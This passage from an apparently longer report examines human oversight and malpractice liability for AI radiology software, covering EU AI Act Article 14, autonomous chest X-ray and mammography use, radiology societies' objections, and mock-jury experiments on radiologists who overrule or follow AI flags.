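Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August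 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to review each medical result, but it does require human confirmation when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In those cases, generally no one may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

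Article 14 is less clear about how a hospital should oversee results that nobody looks at. Staff have to be able to overrule the software in any case. On a lenient reading, it would be enough for a radiologist to audit a sample of the software's reports and be able to reopen any report or switch the software off. On a stricter reading, someone would have to see each result in time to change it, which would rule out much autonomous use. The lenient reading seems to fit the text better, because Article 14 ties the oversight measures to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. No court has been able to rule on the question, because the duty does not yet apply.

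European certification already allows autonomous use. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports chest X-rays alone when it is confident that they are normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025), a summary of a Washington Post article, mentions two studies of AI on chest X-rays. In one, a tool recognised 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, so it would have cleared about nine in every 1,000 abnormal X-rays as normal. In the other, AI was very accurate at excluding disease, but its mistakes were potentially more serious than those of radiologists. If so, *L* in the break-even formula would be larger for the software's mistakes than for a radiologist's, and comparing only the number of misses would make autonomous use look safer than it is.

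| Rule | Must a clinician review each case? |
|---|---|
| US class for triage software | In effect yes, because the usual reading remains the default |
| US authorisation of IDx-DR | No |
| US exemption for decision support | No, but clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but people must be able to oversee and overrule the system |
| European certification of Oxipit's software | Not for X-rays that the software confidently reports as normal |

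England has gone further for some patients, since NICE wants a dermatologist to keep reviewing DERM's benign results on black and brown skin.

### The radiology societies' objections

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA not to create a route to market yet for software that reads scans on its own (letter summarised in Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The societies objected even to software that only identifies normal examinations. They argued that models often perform poorly on new groups of patients, that hospitals use many kinds of equipment, and that no one had a way to ensure that a model stayed accurate. They added that a radiologist takes the patient's circumstances into account and notices other diseases on the scan. They wanted manufacturers to document the safety of supervised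 software first.

But they did favour one autonomous use, in which software would measure osteoporosis, emphysema or fatty liver and notify the patient's doctors directly. Radiologists often see signs of these conditions on a scan done for an injury, and the finding gets buried in the report. The software's findings would be extra, so a mistake would not replace anything a radiologist would have reported.

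Evidence supports the objection about equipment. In the Swiss data, the same software scored cancers very differently on different makes of mammography machine, and in a British programme an equipment upgrade sharply raised the recall rate. These findings justify local testing and continued audits, but they do not show that a radiologist has to read every image indefinitely.

Neither society seems to have withdrawn its objection. Curtis Langlotz, speaking as president of RSNA's board, told The Washington Post that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The ACR's more recent comments to the FDA are about a different question, whether to exempt some radiology software, including triage software, from part of the review before sale. A manufacturer petitioned for that exemption in October 2025. The ACR suggests accreditation as an additional safeguard, beyond oversight of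 the manufacturer or the device. That fits the 2020 argument that a model's accuracy depends on where a hospital uses it.

In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who co-founded a radiology AI company, argues that software and radiologists should do separate tasks. He argues that hospitals have gained little from AI because they added it to workflows that already worked badly. In one of the models he and his co-author propose, AI starts the work, for example by collecting the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then takes over. Both want rigorous clinical testing before hospitals divide the work this way.

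Radiologists would save far more time if they stopped reading the mammograms that software clears, and *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* provides a way to estimate how many more cancers would be missed. At one cutoff, the software cleared 85,220 mammograms, of which 223 were from women with cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers, so relying on the software would have missed 141 more, or one for about every 600 mammograms cleared. Among the mammograms the software did not clear were 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If radiologists found 70% of those once they had fewer mammograms to read, the net increase in missed cancers would be 95. If they found only 10%, it would be 134.

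The loss depends heavily on the cutoff. In MASAI, radiologists found only one cancer in about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, an eighth of that rate. The two groups of women and the software were different, but a programme could choose a stricter cutoff to miss fewer cancers, though it would save less reading time.

### A mock jury and a missed finding

Radiologists who overrule a flag also have to consider how it would look in court. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment that NEJM AI published in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed (652 people) or a missed lung cancer (682 people). Each person read one version of the case, and the researchers decided at random which of five it was. In some versions, AI had found the abnormality, and in others AI had missed it too. Two versions also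 included the AI's error rate. Participants then answered whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" meant siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| Version of the case | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
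| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, about 17 more mock jurors in every 100 blamed the radiologist than when there was no AI. For lung cancer, the difference was about 14 in every 100. When AI had also missed the abnormality, about as many jurors blamed the radiologist as when there was no AI.

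More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when there was no AI. Hindsight bias may be part of the reason. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors find it hard to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality that they can see once someone has pointed it out. An AI flag makes this worse because it shows that the software pointed out the abnormality before the patient came to harm. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them.

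Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is always right, so learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. In the brain bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong cut the share who sided against the radiologist by 24 percentage points. In the lung cancer case, that share fell by less than six points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The 1% error rate for negative results also had a clear effect only in the brain bleed case, so a hospital should not count on error rates to protect its radiologists from every kind of claim.

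The strength of this defence would also depend on the software. For the mammography model in the Swiss data, the radiologist's lawyer could tell the jury that more than 97% of flags are wrong. At the ten hospitals that tested the newer stroke software, only 6% of flags were wrong, and jurors who heard that figure might blame the doctor even more. A hospital that has never audited its software has no local figure to give the jury.

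### Reading before and after the flag

In an experiment that Nature Health published in March 2026, the same group varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with a suspected stroke. Doctors wanted to give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can make a brain bleed worse, so they ordered a CT scan first. The AI flagged the scan, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the flag and reached the same conclusion both times.

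AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (nearly 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the case described a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when it described two. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these figures is about 41%.

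When the radiologist read the scan twice, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment without AI. An independent first reading might therefore cancel the extra blame for contradicting the software, although the two groups came from different experiments. Jurors might also have been impressed by the number of readings. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need a third version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice, both times after seeing the flag.

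It is unclear whether the extra reading helps patients as much as it helps radiologists in front of a jury. In the Milan experiment, giving their own rating first hardly protected radiologists from the AI's wrong ratings. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the time. That depends on how much the patient loses by waiting. If the radiologist has opened the scan before the alert arrives, as at the embolism sites, recording a first answer takes seconds. But a patient who needs an urgent drug waits longer for it if the radiologist has to finish a full reading before seeing the flag and then read the scan again.

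### Why radiologists might accept a flag they doubt

When a radiologist correctly overrules an AI's flag, the patient avoids needless tests and nobody sues, but if the radiologist is wrong, jurors may blame them more than if no AI had been used. Accepting a doubtful flag and ordering another scan usually carries less legal risk, because a needless scan seldom causes a healthy patient an injury worth suing over. Baird, one of the researchers, said in the Penn State release that these incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

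An invented example shows how this can harm patients. Suppose, as before, that a needless scan does 0.1 units of harm and a dismissed cancer does 2, and that the scan would find the cancer. Ignoring delay, the scan does more good than harm if the patient's chance of cancer is above 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a dismissed cancer count three times as much to the radiologist, the radiologist will order the scan when the chance is above 0.1/6.1, or about 1.6%. The radiologist would therefore scan 1,000 patients who each have a 3% chance of cancer, preventing 60 units of harm in the 30 who have it but causing 97 in the 970 who don't.

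In the break-even formula, this kind of defensive checking lowers *m*, because the radiologist dismisses fewer real cases, but it also lowers *s*, because the check stops fewer false alarms. If the radiologist forwards nearly every flag, the patient still waits for the reading but gains very little from it. Extra readings done only for legal protection raise *D* for urgent diseases.

The experiment also suggests that radiologists have an incentive to accept the software's negative results. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a brain bleed, jurors judge the radiologist no more harshly than one who had no AI, and considerably less harshly if they learn that only 1% of the software's negative results are wrong. This incentive is a problem when the check is meant to find what the software missed. But a radiologist who is the only one to miss something looks bad, so the incentive matters mainly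 when the software is right about most negative scans and the radiologist has little time.

It isn't known how often radiologists act on these incentives. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which more than 52% of respondents reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read brain scans remotely, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own impression. About a third said the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits. Radiologists who distrust a flag may still order a scan because of it, so the survey does not rule out defensive checking.

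### What mock juries cannot settle

These experiments measured opinions about a short written case. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, note that participants had far less information than real jurors. They heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with anyone. The share of participants who sided with the patient is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would win in court. The differences between versions of the case are still useful because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random.

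Both experiments also involved a missed disease, so no participant judged a doctor who waited to confirm a correct flag while the patient got worse, or one who acted on a false alarm and injured a healthy person. A hospital deciding whether to treat before the check needs to know how jurors would judge both cases. If jurors blame a doctor for contradicting a correct flag, they might also blame one who waited an hour to act on it, but that is a guess.

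There seems to be no published judgment yet on a clinician who wrongly overruled an AI flag. According to Penn State's release, researchers use hypothetical cases because most malpractice claims end in a private settlement, and those that reach court can take years.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor who had either followed or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose. In each case, the chemotherapy had harmed the patient, who had ovarian cancer. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, whereas American jurors choose between experts hired by each side.

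Americans, German physicians and German laypeople all thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept AI advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. But a doctor who rejected that advice also departed from standard care, which could explain the lower rating. It is fairer to compare two doctors who both gave a nonstandard dose. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated the doctor 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German physicians made a similar distinction, but German laypeople rated the two about equally. The American result agrees with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a March 2020 survey that used nearly the same case.

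Following AI advice therefore seems to give doctors some legal protection, even when they are judged by the kind of expert who would advise a German court. But choosing a dose is different from reading a scan, and every patient in the study had been harmed. The study does not show how people would judge a doctor who followed AI advice that was obviously wrong.

### Liability when no clinician reviews

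Christoph Wald of the ACR, quoted in Medical Brief, says radiologists in the United States are currently liable because a licensed physician has to approve the AI's findings. That reasoning doesn't apply if no physician sees the finding. Medical Brief adds that liability could change if autonomous radiology software reaches the American market.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for harm from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41% preferred to share responsibility with the manufacturer. Six years ago, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a paper on the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. At the time, a clinician nearly always made the final decision, so courts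 could hold the clinician responsible instead.

When an AI system works autonomously, its manufacturer is the most obvious party to hold liable. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance for it. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has said that the company does so. In the European Union, a new product liability directive will cover software sold from 9 December 2026. Injured patients will be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

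Both could be hard to prove. Every screening test misses some disease, so one missed cancer does not make the software defective. The patient may also have to show that ordinary care would have found the cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the mammography software cleared, so more than a third of those women might have been no better off with a radiologist.

The hospital could be liable too, because it decides which patients the software assesses, what cutoff to use and whether anyone audits the results. If staff photograph a lesion that the manufacturer says is unsuitable, or leave the cutoff unchanged after new equipment shifts the scores, the manufacturer can reasonably blame the hospital. A hospital that plans to stop reviewing cases should specify in its contract who pays for each kind of error, and ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers results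 no clinician has seen.
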